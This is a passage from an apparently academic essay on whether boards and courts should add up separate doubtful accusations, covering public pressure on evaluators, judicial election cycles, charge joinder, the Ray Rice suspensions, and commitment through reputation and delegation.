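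Counting offences in this way also produces non-monotone verdicts. Futility Closet's *New Light* (2017) retells a puzzle from the mathematician George Szpiro about two men who each face a charge that is 90 per cent likely to be true. One was acquitted in the past of a charge that was also 90 per cent likely to be true. The other went to prison on a charge that was 95 per cent likely to be true. If the court adds today's charges to the old ones, the first man is 99 per cent likely to have committed at least one crime and has never been punished, so he should go to prison. The second is only 85.5 per cent likely to have committed both crimes and has already served one term, so he should go free, even though today's evidence against him is just as strong. A board whose only penalty is dismissal avoids this problem because it does not judge managers again after dismissing them.

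Another defence of current practice rests on what a charge is. In Cohen's best-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid to get in. Any given spectator is 50.1 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, which would satisfy the civil standard, but few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against a spectator on that figure alone. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* attributes much of the puzzle to how such examples are built. They start with a person, as the aggregate rule does, and the question is whether that person has done some loosely described thing. In real cases, the court starts with a specified act and decides whether the defendant committed it.

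This describes the separate rule accurately but does not yet justify it. Ruth and Omar have each specified an act, but the board could still ask whether both are mistaken. The same article questions the law's traditional reluctance to combine probabilities when deciding liability, so it gives the separate rule only limited support.

Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996) think that criminal courts have sound reasons not to accumulate doubtful charges, but that these reasons often don't apply elsewhere. In other settings, they call adverse decisions based on accumulated doubtful charges "often justifiable both morally and mathematically", in a passage that Pei and Strulovici quote. For instance, a school can remove a teacher after several doubtful complaints without declaring the teacher guilty of any of them. The argument is strongest where the decision is mainly a precaution and does the person little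 harm. It is weaker for a dismissal that ends a career, which is the kind of penalty that Pei and Strulovici have in mind.

Their main criticism of this literature is that it assumes offences occur independently and that the rule has no effect on the quality of the evidence. Harel and Porat's figure of 99 per cent depends on the first assumption, and their argument about deterrence depends on the second. Both assumptions can hold for offences committed before anyone expected charges to be added up. They are least plausible when managers know the rule and the evidence consists of reports from people who also know it.

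### Evidence that predicts guilt but does not deter

Some scholars defend the law's refusal to use informative evidence by arguing that even evidence that predicts guilt well adds nothing to deterrence if it raises the chance of conviction equally for offenders and innocent people.

*Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (Sanchirico, 2001) applies this idea to a person's record and reputation. It distinguishes such predictive evidence from the traces an act leaves, such as a witness's memory or a damaged lock. If the main purpose of trials is to influence what people do outside court, traces are more useful, because they depend on whether the person committed the act. For example, a manager whose reputation is so bad that the board would dismiss them on any pretext has nothing to lose by making another threat.

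The conclusion does not hold for every use of a bad record. In the one-witness example, the board convicted after one report in five. If it convicted after every report because of the manager's record, the difference between a guilty manager's chance of conviction and an innocent one's would grow from 0.1 to 0.5, and deterrence would improve. The difference would fall to zero only if the board would dismiss the manager on the record alone. A ban on character evidence therefore has to be justified by the risk that evaluators give a record too much weight, or by fairness to people who have changed.

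Pei and Strulovici suggest a further reason for the ban on character evidence (Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence). When managers differ in character, Omar's report is evidence about the manager's character, and so about Ruth's complaint. A board that lets one accusation support another in this way is using a form of character evidence, and under the aggregate rule, doing so weakens the reports it relies on.

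Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, make a related argument about the gatecrashers. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accused not done it. The attendance figures fail this test because they would be practically the same whether or not a particular spectator had paid. If the organisers could collect damages from any spectator on those figures, buying a ticket would give no protection, and fewer people would buy one. An eyewitness who says that a spectator climbed the fence may be wrong, but would be much less likely to say so about someone who came through the gate.

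By this test, adding Ruth's report to Omar's is acceptable in principle. Each of them is more likely to report if the manager has threatened them, so the combined evidence depends on what the manager did. But once people respond to the aggregate rule, reports become almost as likely without an offence as with one, and testimony begins to resemble the attendance figures. The arguments of Sanchirico and of Enoch, Spectre and Fisher concern the incentives of potential offenders. Pei and Strulovici add that witnesses respond to the rule as well, so a kind of evidence that is sensitive under one rule may not be under another.

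Incentives cannot fully explain the common reaction to the gatecrasher case. Most people would still object to the verdict if it were secret and the rodeo had closed for good, so that no future spectator could learn from it. People who find the verdict unfair to the individual would still have a reason to reject it, but a judge who cares only about incentives would not, because the spectator has already paid or not paid, and the attendance figures are the best evidence of whether he did. Such a judge has good reason to announce in advance that the court will ignore the figures, but no reason to ignore them once the case has begun.

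## Social and organisational pressure on the evaluator

A judge who only wants to decide the present case correctly may already have a reason to abandon an announced rule. Most boards also have to think about customers, employees, shareholders or journalists, who hear about the accusations but rarely about the reasons for the rule. Pei and Strulovici remark in the 2020 version that firms face more social pressure to dismiss a manager who is 99 per cent likely to have abused one of two subordinates, although the separate rule protects that manager. They add that political parties have an incentive to ostracise members with bad reputations to win back popularity. Pei and Strulovici use both remarks to argue that the separate rule needs commitment, but they offer no data for them, and their model does not include a public that watches the evaluator.

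### A model of public pressure

A small model, which is not from their paper, makes the point about firms more precise. Let P be the probability, in the public's eyes, that the manager threatened anyone. Acquittal costs the board k × P, for instance in lost customers or resignations. Breaking its announced rule costs the board r, for instance in lawsuits or lost trust. When the rule requires acquittal, the board breaks it if

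k × P > r, which is the same as P > r/k

With k = 1 and r = 0.8, the loss from acquittal is 0.99 if the public is 99 per cent sure that the manager did something. This exceeds r, so the board dismisses the manager. If the public is only 75 per cent sure, the loss is 0.75, which is below r, so the board keeps to its rule.

Under a trusted separate rule, two reports lead to these same probabilities: 75 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 and 99 per cent with one of 0.9. In general, the separate rule survives the pressure only if

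r/k ≥ 1 − (1 − π*)²

The board with r = 0.8 can therefore keep a separate rule with a threshold of 0.5 but not one with a threshold of 0.9. If it announces 0.9, it will in practice dismiss anyone whom the public thinks more than 80 per cent likely to have committed at least one offence, which is the aggregate rule with a threshold of 0.8. If the public judges the probabilities correctly, the 2020 version's results for a heavy penalty then apply. The offence rate approaches 80 per cent instead of zero, and one in five of those dismissed is innocent.

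The public may also be wrong. In the first example with Ruth and Omar, outsiders who took the two threats to be unrelated would put the probability of at least one at 82 per cent. If the board knows that a feud lies behind both reports, its own estimate may be far lower, but its loss from acquitting is still 0.82, so it gives in.

Some of the public may also be angry about unfair dismissals. Suppose dismissal harms the board by m × (1 − P), which increases with the probability that the manager is innocent. The board then breaks the rule if P exceeds (r + m)/(k + m), which is 0.9 when m = 1. This protects more managers, but not the one whose probability of guilt is 99 per cent. Protecting that manager would require m to be at least 19, so the outcry over dismissing someone clearly innocent would have to harm the board at least 19 times as much as the outcry over keeping someone clearly guilty.

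### When the organisation profits from the accused

The pressure instead favours acquittal if the manager is a star salesperson whose departure would cost the firm s. When a rule requires acquittal, the board now breaks it only if k × P > r + s. With k = 1, r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the board never breaks the rule, because P cannot exceed 1.

If the rule requires dismissal, keeping the manager avoids the loss of s but incurs losses of r and k × P, so the board keeps the manager if s > r + k × P. With a threshold of 0.9, P is at least 0.9 in such cases, and s would have to exceed 1.7. For managers worth between 0.2 and 1.7, the board follows the rule whether it requires dismissal or not, because its interest in keeping them is strong enough to offset the public pressure but too weak to prevent a required dismissal. A manager worth more than 1.8 keeps the job even if everyone is certain of the offence.

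Reports cannot harm such a manager, and subordinates who realise this have little reason to make any. Their silence keeps P low, which makes the manager even safer. The firm can also lower P by keeping complaints confidential. If outsiders have heard nothing and put the probability at 10 per cent, any manager worth more than 0.9 is safe, however strong the evidence inside the firm.

### Officials who want approval

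This section simply assumes the cost k × P, but political economists have tried to explain why officials who know better would follow public opinion. According to Snyder (2011), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts defined pandering in a 2001 paper as choosing the policy that voters believe is best for them while knowing that another would serve them better.

In 1950, facing a difficult re-election campaign, Governor Earl Warren of California, later Chief Justice of the United States, proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for the staff of the University of California. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

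News coverage usually reduces pandering but can increase it when journalists are fair but sometimes mistaken, according to Snyder's summary of a model by Ashworth and Shotts (2010). Voters in the model re-elect an official who does the popular thing unless someone proves it wrong, but re-elect one who does the unpopular thing only if someone proves it right. An official who fears that the press will wrongly criticise an unpopular decision therefore makes the popular one.

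This asymmetry is particularly bad for a board that decides on testimony alone. If it acquits a manager whom most people think guilty, it can rarely prove later that the manager was innocent. It would find it even harder to prove that the rule deters misconduct, because it would have to count threats that nobody made.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when the public does better with officials it can remove. Their model has two decisions, one after the other. In each, the public favours one of two options, and its favourite is the better one with probability v > 1/2. The official always knows which option is better, but shares the public's interests only with probability g. An accountable official, called a politician, stands for re-election between the two decisions, while an independent one, called a judge, stays for both.

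An accountable official weighs the satisfaction of making the decision she believes in against the value of keeping her post. If the post matters more to her, she chooses the popular option every time, whatever she knows. The public then learns nothing about her from her first decision. The expected number of right decisions, out of two, is

- 2v if the public decides for itself
- 2g if an independent official decides
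- v + g if an accountable official decides and the post matters more to her
- g × [1 + g + 2v(1 − g)] if an accountable official decides and the decision matters more to her

The table applies these formulas to two invented cases, assuming that nobody finds out whether the first decision was right until after the vote.

| Who decides | v = 0.6, g = 0.8 | v = 0.9, g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1.20 | 1.80 |
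| Independent official | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Accountable official, post matters more | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Accountable official, decision matters more | 1.63 | 1.57 |

An official who cares more about keeping her post than about the decision is never the best choice. She decides as the public would the first time and does as she likes the second time, so either the public itself or an independent official would do better. An official who cares more about the decision than about her post is always better than an independent one, because voters can replace her if her first decision suggests that she does not share their interests.

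Accountable officials also have less reason to investigate a case. Suppose making the right decision is worth 1 to an official, the effort of investigating takes away 0.2, and v is 0.6. An independent official investigates, because the public's guess is wrong 40 per cent of the time. An accountable official who shares the public's interests investigates only if keeping her post is worth no more than 0.5 to her. Otherwise, she does what is popular without investigating. A board in her position would read the newspapers instead of interviewing Ruth and Omar.

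The conclusions change if the truth comes out quickly. Maskin and Tirole find that when voters are likely enough to learn whether the first decision was right, even officials who care mostly about keeping their posts make the right decision. They also find that independent officials do better when the risk of the majority oppressing a minority is large enough. An accused manager is a minority of one, and the truth seldom comes out in cases without physical evidence, so both conditions favour independence. But independence only makes k zero. A board member with no public to please may still want to punish whoever is probably guilty of something, and will then find the separate rule just as hard to follow.

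### Evaluators who want to follow the rules

In the pressure model, a larger r always makes the board more faithful to its rule. Huey (2024), in *Institutional Design of Criminal Justice Processes*, finds that a stronger wish to obey the law can first move a decision away from what the law requires. Her thesis models someone who decides both the verdict and the sentence. This person wants no punishment for the innocent and a certain sentence for the guilty, and also dislikes departing from the legal standard of proof or the legally prescribed sentence. A weight α measures how strong that dislike is. If p is the probability of guilt, the sentence after a conviction is

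(p × preferred sentence + α × prescribed sentence) / (1 + α)

With α = 0, the prescribed sentence has no influence. As α grows, the sentence approaches the prescribed one.

The verdict is less straightforward. A disciplinary panel might be 95 per cent sure that a manager is guilty, under a rule that requires it to convict above 50 per cent. It thinks a guilty manager deserves a one-month suspension, but the company's code prescribes three. In Huey's model, each departure from the rules reduces the panel's utility by α times the square of the departure, measured in months for the sentence and in probability for the verdict.

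| Weight on following the code (α) | Suspension if convicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 months | convict |
| 1 | 1.98 months | acquit |
| 20 | 2.90 months | convict |

A panel that ignores the code convicts and imposes the short suspension it prefers. A panel that cares only about the code convicts and imposes almost the full three months. In between, for any α from about 0.3 to 15, the panel finds three months too harsh but dislikes imposing less, so it acquits to avoid the choice. These numbers are invented, and the range depends on how the model weighs months against probabilities.

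Dividing the work between two bodies changes the outcome. If a second panel with the same views and α = 1 sets the suspension, the first panel convicts. The suspension is still 1.98 months, but the second panel bears the discomfort of departing from the code. Huey calls this free-riding, and it may be one reason a disciplinary panel finds it easier to convict when the chief executive decides what happens next.

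A board that can only dismiss or acquit cannot soften the penalty. In this model, a decider with no concern for the code convicts if the probability of guilt is more than half the ratio of the minimum penalty to the penalty a guilty person deserves. If dismissal is 1.5 times as harsh as the board thinks right, the board convicts when the probability of guilt is above 75 per cent. If dismissal is more than twice as harsh, the board acquits even a manager who is certainly guilty. A heavy penalty, which Pei and Strulovici need for their results, may therefore make a board more lenient while the public pushes it towards dismissal.

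There is some evidence that penalties affect verdicts. Huey describes work by Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century London, where juries became more likely to convict after capital punishment and transportation to the colonies ended. In an experiment by Kaplan and Krupa (1986), students who believed the punishments were real convicted least often when told that an authority would choose a moderate to severe one. Other results are less clear. Silveira (2017), using data from North Carolina, estimates that shorter potential sentences would lower the conviction rate at trial, but that more defendants would accept plea bargains and the total number punished would rise.

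### Judges close to an election

Elected judges provide some of the best evidence on public pressure, because the date of the next vote is known in advance and does not depend on the cases before the court. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no retention vote every ten years. Judges in the same district often have different election years, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a judge's own election from changes in local opinion.

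Huber and Gordon found that judges gave significantly longer sentences as their elections approached. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or about 30 to 45 days for each sentence in the data. The size of the effect is surprising because these judges serve ten-year terms and run unopposed, which should make them among the least exposed to voters.

Their explanation is that voters know almost nothing about most judges but may hear about one scandalous case, and the complaint is nearly always that the sentence was too short. Victims' groups and the police publicise lenient sentences, and a released offender who commits another crime makes news. Overly harsh sentences attract less attention because nearly all convicts say theirs was too severe. A judge in Chicago lost an election in 1986 after acquitting someone accused of attacking a police officer.

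People seem to want harsher sentences partly because they know little about each case. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment by Roberts and Edwards (1989) in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. In the pressure model, k × P may likewise be large because outsiders know little more than that there were two accusations. If so, publishing more about a case could sometimes reduce the pressure on a board.

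Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, reach a different conclusion with data from the same state sentencing commission. In their theory, judges care about their reputations, so as an election approaches, those with a record of severe sentences become milder and those with a record of light ones become harsher. Their evidence supports this pattern. Huber and Gordon instead predict that every judge becomes harsher, and their tests favour that view. Average sentences could still rise under Cohen and colleagues' theory if more judges were trying to lose a reputation for leniency than for severity.

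The disagreement matters little for a board that follows the separate rule. Such a board acquits nearly everyone who is reported, so its record is lenient, and both theories predict that its members would become harsher as their own reappointment approached.

Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar cycle in Washington State, where sentences for serious crimes were about 10 per cent longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Much of the increase came from judges exceeding the state's guideline range, which they did about 50 per cent more often. This is closer to the board's problem than the change in average sentence length, because the judges departed more often from a rule announced in advance when they needed votes.

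All three studies concern sentencing, which happens after a plea or verdict has settled guilt. A judge who adds a month to a robber's sentence may be much less willing to convict someone whom the rule requires the court to acquit. There is also some evidence from civil cases. Besley and Payne (2003), cited by Maskin and Tirole, found that people file more employment discrimination charges in US states where judges stand for re-election. They attribute this to the judges' incentives, presumably because employees expect more generous awards. If that is right, potential accusers notice what evaluators want and act on it, as witnesses do in Pei and Strulovici's model. However, Maskin and Tirole also mention work by Hanssen and others suggesting that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones.

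### News coverage and crowds

People who don't face election also respond to their surroundings. In *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, Philippe and Ouss (2018) studied French criminal trials in which jurors take part in sentencing, and compared sentences according to television news coverage shortly before the verdict. The stories were about other crimes, and their timing was effectively random with respect to the defendant's case. Sentences were about three months longer after coverage of crime, and the effect faded quickly.

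French jurors don't need anyone's approval to keep their jobs, so this looks more like a change of mood than pandering. It suggests that a scandal at another firm could affect how a company board treats its own manager. The scandal might also lead the board to overestimate how often managers offend, which would make it think guilt more likely in every report it receives.

In *Favoritism under Social Pressure* (2005), Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast studied the time that referees in the Spanish football league added to the end of matches for stoppages. Referees added nearly two minutes more when the home team was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead. They showed no such bias when the match was not close and extra time was unlikely to matter. The bias also varied with the size and composition of the crowd, which supports the explanation that referees wanted to satisfy the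 spectators.

Like the board, a referee applies a rule that leaves some room for judgment, and onlookers can see roughly what it requires. The referees used that room where it could change the result. An evaluator under the separate rule has similar room whenever the probability of a specific offence is close to the threshold, and outsiders could hardly tell a biased estimate from an honest one. The comparison is weaker for flagrant breaches of the rule, because a referee has discretion to add two extra minutes, whereas the board has none to dismiss a manager whom the announced rule clearly protects.

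### Whether people can judge charges separately

Some evaluators may break the separate rule without feeling any pressure, because they cannot keep the accusations apart. US prosecutors can join several charges in one trial, and judges then instruct the jury to consider the evidence on each charge separately. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers know the power of such instructions to be "unmitigated fiction".

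*Stacked*, a 2023 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, summarises research on how jurors respond when several charges are tried together. Farrin (1989) reviewed seven studies of mock jurors, who tended to confuse evidence from different charges and to add it together. People who learn of one bad trait tend to infer others, so a second charge can make the first seem more plausible. The effect of joining charges was larger when the evidence was weak.

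That last result is a problem for the separate rule. It differs from the aggregate rule only when each charge falls short on its own, which is also when jurors seem most likely to add the charges up. A panel that hears Ruth and Omar on the same afternoon may therefore apply something like the aggregate rule while sincerely believing that it has judged each charge separately. In the pressure model, r would not restrain the panel, because the panel would not know that it had broken the separate rule.

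Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, so evidence from real trials is a useful check. Leipold and Abbasi (2006) analysed federal criminal cases and found that facing several charges raised the odds of a guilty verdict by more than 10 per cent, after accounting for the severity of the crime, the type of lawyer, the federal circuit, and whether a judge or jury decided. The effect grew with the number of charges.

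*Stacked* adds more recent and broader data, combining records of federal charges since at least 2004 with state records from Arkansas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Tennessee for 2009 to 2013. Defendants with more charges were convicted more often in both federal and state courts. The note focuses on "charge stacking", in which prosecutors file overlapping charges to put pressure on a defendant. In one 2004 case, a farmer whose goats had strayed faced 170 misdemeanour charges, one for each goat, before the district attorney dropped the charges.

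According to the note, its data are consistent with charge stacking but do not prove it, and they are even weaker evidence of how juries reason. Prosecutors may file more charges when the crime is worse or the evidence stronger, and either could raise the conviction rate. The records also lack complete information on the type of crime. Many of the convictions are guilty pleas, so no jury considered those charges together, and the defendants may have pleaded guilty because they feared a long sentence.

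Arithmetic alone would also produce a correlation between the number of charges and the chance of conviction. Suppose a jury keeps charges separate and convicts on 60 per cent of them, and the outcomes are unrelated. It would then convict 60 per cent of defendants with one charge, 84 per cent of those with two and 94 per cent of those with three on at least one charge. Showing that jurors fail to follow the instruction to keep charges separate requires comparing verdicts on the same charge, with the same evidence, when it is tried alone and when it is tried with another. This comparison is possible in mock trials but generally not with court records.

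Even then, a higher conviction rate is not necessarily a reasoning error, because a second charge, like other character evidence, can be informative about the first. People find it harder to ignore informative evidence than irrelevant evidence.

### The Ray Rice suspensions

In February 2014, the American football player Ray Rice knocked his fiancée unconscious in a casino lift. In July, the National Football League (NFL) suspended him for two games. Many people found this far too lenient. In August, the league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, admitted he had got the decision wrong and announced a standard six-game suspension for a first offence of domestic violence.

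On 8 September, the website TMZ published a video from inside the lift showing the punch. Rice's team, the Baltimore Ravens, ended his contract that day, and the NFL suspended him indefinitely. Rice appealed, arguing that the league was punishing him twice for the same act. The league replied that he had misled it about what happened. In November the arbitrator, former federal judge Barbara Jones, found that he had not misled the league and overturned the second suspension as arbitrary.

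Jones's findings imply that the league had learned nothing about Rice's conduct or his account of it that justified a new penalty. Since July, the public had learned more and reacted more strongly. In terms of the pressure model, P was already close to 1 in July because the assault was not in dispute, and the video mainly raised k. The league had also shown in August that it could respond to criticism by changing the standard for future cases while leaving its earlier decision in place, but after the video it changed the penalty in that earlier case.

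The case concerns one offence and the size of a penalty, so it does not test whether an evaluator would abandon the separate rule when several accusations are individually weak. It does show that a successful appeal may restore little. Jones could cancel the suspension, but she could not make a team employ Rice, and he never played in the NFL again. The 31 other teams had made him no promises about how they would treat players accused of violence, so they broke no rule by not signing him, and any team that did sign him would have faced the public's anger alone.

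## Keeping an evaluator to the announced rule

In the pressure model, a board keeps its promise to acquit only if it would lose enough by breaking it. This loss, r, is taken as given in the model. A board can create or raise it by caring about later cases, by handing the decision to someone else, or by adopting procedures that make the promise harder to break.

### Repeated cases

Let g be the board's gain from one departure, v its gain in each later case from being believed, and δ the weight it gives the next case relative to the present one. If a single departure destroys people's trust for good, the board loses δv in the next case, δ²v in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps the rule if

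g ≤ δv / (1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ g / (g + v)

With g = 3 and v = 1, δ must be at least 0.75. If outsiders notice only half of all departures, the expected loss halves and δ must be at least about 0.86.

The weight δ depends on patience, the time between cases, and the evaluator's chance of still serving when the next case arrives. A board that hears a complaint every two years and discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gives the next case a weight of about 0.90. If a member has an 80 per cent chance of still serving by then, the weight falls to 0.72, which is too low for that member to keep to the rule in this example.

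If a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 and a wrongful dismissal is weighted to match the threshold, the board's gain g from dismissing a manager after two reports is exactly π* when people trust the separate rule. At a threshold of 0.5, acquittal has an expected loss of 0.75 and dismissal 0.25, so the gain is 0.5. In the earlier comparison at the same threshold, 9 per cent of managers offended while the board kept to the separate rule and 28 per cent offended once it departed from the rule. Almost all the offenders kept their jobs, so trust in the rule prevents about 0.19 wrongful acquittals per manager. The weight δ on the next manager must therefore be at least 0.5/0.69, or 0.72. A company with hundreds of managers should easily meet this condition, provided that its managers would hear about a departure.

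Trust may also return after a while, which reduces the penalty for departing from the rule. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, study a government that promises zero inflation and gains from breaking the promise by surprise. After a surprise, people expect high inflation for one period, then trust the government again. In their example, the loss from this punishment equals the gain from the surprise, but it comes a period later, so the government discounts it. The promise of zero inflation is therefore not credible. The lowest rate the government can credibly promise is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the rate it would choose without any promise, or about a nineteenth of that rate if δ is 0.9.

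A board in this position might likewise do better to announce a less ambitious rule that it can keep. With g = 3 and v = 1, distrust that lasts one case is never enough to make the board keep its promise. If δ is 0.9, distrust has to last at least four cases. Barro and Gordon find that punishments of different lengths can all be consistent with rational expectations, and they have no satisfactory way to predict which length people will adopt.

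They also point out that the mechanism fails if everyone knows when the last period will be. A board hearing its last case has no future trust to protect. Managers foresee this, so the board gains nothing by keeping the rule in the second-to-last case either, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end lowers δ but doesn't cause this unraveling.

### Checking a rule that convicts with some probability

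Reputation can work even if most people doubt the board at first. Suppose outsiders think there is a 1 per cent chance that the board is a type that always follows its rule. Each time they think a departure is more likely than not and see none, the probability they give to that type at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Six doublings take it from 1 to 64 per cent, so a board that imitates this type surprises outsiders at most six times before they expect it to comply.

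Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show more generally that a very patient player does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it could commit, provided others give some positive probability to a type that always takes the action to which the player would most like to commit. The result needs changing when players move in turn, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. The board moves after the witnesses, so if no two people ever report the same manager, nobody learns how the board would treat two reports.

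The best rules in the 2021 version of Pei and Strulovici's paper are even harder to check, because they convict with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so any single verdict after two reports is consistent with them. Suppose the rule calls for dismissal in 20 per cent of two-report cases and the board secretly dismisses managers in 40 per cent. If outsiders withdraw their trust after four or more dismissals in ten cases, they catch the dishonest board 62 per cent of the time and wrongly punish an honest one 12 per cent of the time. Barro and Gordon expect the same difficulty when chance events affect inflation, and conclude that the best punishment would then probably not last for ever.

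If complaints are confidential, even a long record may not show outsiders whether an evaluator is following the announced rule. If 100 managers each face one report and 10 each face two, a board that dismisses 10 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second makes 12 dismissals. A board that dismisses 2 per cent of the first group and everyone in the second also makes 12. Outsiders who see only the total cannot tell the boards apart. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) calls such strategies indistinguishable and treats a switch between them as an undetectable deviation.

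The board could publish the number of reports in each case without naming anyone, so that verdict frequencies would eventually reveal the rule. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) shows that when the frequencies of outcomes reveal a player's strategy in this way, a very patient player can generally do as well as by committing publicly, even to acting at random. But learning can be slow. In one setting in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), a player who always acts as promised can eventually get almost the full benefit of commitment, but this takes so long that the average payoff is no better than in the worst equilibrium of a single round.

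Limited experience is also a problem for rules that leave managers almost indifferent. In the one-witness example, offending stops being worthwhile once the board convicts after more than 20 per cent of reports, and the board committed to 21 per cent. If managers judge the board by its last 100 verdicts, more than a third of the time they will by chance see fewer than 20 convictions, and offending will look worthwhile. If the board convicted after 30 per cent of reports, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time, but the board would dismiss 30 innocent managers per 1,000 instead of 21. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) points to the usual theory's assumption that indifferent people choose whatever suits the leader as a sign of this fragility.

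### Delegation

The board can let someone with different values decide, instead of relying on its own future interests. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that society can gain from a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create inflation, so people expect less of it. But employment then varies too much when large supply shocks hit. The ideal banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

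The one-witness example has a similar trade-off. The board's own threshold of 0.9 led to weighted errors of 600 per 1,000 managers, and a threshold of 0.5 reduced them to 280. A delegate who sincerely applied a threshold of 0.1 would reduce them to 193, almost as low as the 189 under full commitment. But if an unexpected document puts the probability of guilt at 30 per cent in some cases, this delegate would dismiss those managers, at an expected loss of 6.3 each on the board's scale. A delegate with a threshold of 0.5 would acquit them, at an expected loss of 0.3 each. About 15 such cases per 1,000 managers would make the more moderate delegate the better choice.

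The right delegate for the separate rule is someone who thinks only a specific incident justifies a dismissal. An arbitrator trained in criminal law may well believe this. Pei and Strulovici's theorems imply that a delegate with suitable values needs no further commitment.

An organisation may also be able to change a delegate's incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit to the totals of its tax-audit policy but not to the details, because outsiders cannot verify how it divides the audit budget. They find that the government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it delegates the audits to a manager and bases the manager's incentives on the totals alone. In the earlier tax example, deterrence required auditing just over half of the returns that claimed no tax was due, although every audit then lost 4. A manager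 whose pay depends on reaching that number, and who doesn't bear the loss, would still carry out the audits.

A company could copy this by reappointing disciplinary panels only if they dismiss roughly the announced share of reported managers. Such a target is weak because a panel could reach the total of 12 dismissals above by dismissing everyone with two accusers. A quota would also give the panel a personal reason to convict, which few employees would consider fair.

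Delegation raises the question of who stops the board from taking the decision back. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the incentive to break promises, because a government tempted to create inflation is just as tempted not to enforce the contract. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff recalls that referees raised a similar objection to his 1985 paper, that a government could strip away a bank's independence whenever convenient. He answers that independence creates frictions and barriers, which may be enough.

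The repeated-case condition shows how much friction the board needs. If overruling its panel costs it f, for example because it must first break an employment contract or win a shareholder vote, it leaves the panel alone as long as

g ≤ f + δv / (1 − δ)

With g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.6, future trust is worth only 1.5, so the friction has to add at least another 1.5. Delegating to a panel still leaves a commitment problem, because the panel can be overruled, but it helps if overruling the panel is slower, more public or more expensive than simply deciding the case differently.

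Rogoff cites the history of inflation as evidence that such barriers work. In 1992, inflation exceeded 40 per cent in 45 countries. By 2019, after most countries had made their central banks more independent, the International Monetary Fund expected inflation of only 1.6 per cent in advanced economies. He acknowledges that cheap Chinese imports and computers contributed, but thinks the timing of the declines in different countries points mainly to independence. He also mentions Argentina and Venezuela as countries where independence was severely compromised. However, Rogoff proposed the idea himself, and many other things changed over the same years. A disciplinary panel inside a company has much weaker protection than most central banks, because the people it might disappoint usually choose its members.

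### Procedures that remove information

Having a different panel hear each complaint removes the temptation to convict on the combined accusations. If one panel hears Ruth's complaint and another hears Omar's, and neither knows of the other case, each can only judge whether one specific threat took place. Instructing a single panel to consider the charges separately relies instead on its self-control.

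Separate panels also come close to the linear rule. If each dismisses the manager after a report with probability q, and their decisions are independent, two reports lead to dismissal with probability

1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²

When q is 0.3 per cent, this is 0.599 per cent, compared with the 0.6 per cent that the linear rule requires. When q is 20 per cent, it is 36 per cent, compared with the required 40. The shortfall makes offences complements, which encourages managers to threaten both subordinates. In practice, secrecy may be the bigger difficulty, because colleagues talk and journalists write about both complaints. A panel that has read the newspaper can no longer judge one complaint without knowing about the other.

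US federal courts can order separate trials when trying charges together would prejudice a party. When they try the charges together, they rely partly on limits on character evidence. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using someone's other crimes or acts to show that they have a certain character and therefore probably committed the act in question. The same evidence may be admissible for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, a plan or identity. A jury deciding about Ruth can therefore hear Omar's testimony, with an instruction to use it only for the permitted purpose. The jury then has all the same information, so the rule depends on jurors following the instruction.

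Rules 413 to 415, which Congress added in 1994, relax the ban for sexual assault and child molestation. Rules 413 and 414 apply to criminal cases and Rule 415 to civil ones. They allow courts to admit evidence that the accused committed other offences of the same kind, and juries may consider it on any relevant matter. Such cases often rest on testimony, as Pei and Strulovici's do. The exceptions let one accusation support another, but they do not introduce the aggregate rule, because the jury must still decide whether the accused committed the offence charged.

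How much Omar's report supports Ruth's depends on how offenders behave. If managers decide independently whether to threaten each subordinate, Omar's report adds nothing to Ruth's. If every manager threatens either both subordinates or neither, Omar's report raises the probability that Ruth was threatened from 57 to 94 per cent in the first example, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. Excluding his report would then protect a manager who is probably a serial abuser, but admitting it makes conviction depend on a second accuser, with the same drawbacks as under the aggregate rule.

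Lawmakers have made larger exceptions too. In the 2021 version, Pei and Strulovici write that pretrial detention decisions and organised crime laws have used the aggregate rule itself. Any organisation that can set procedural limits can presumably make exceptions to them.

### Procedures that make departures costly

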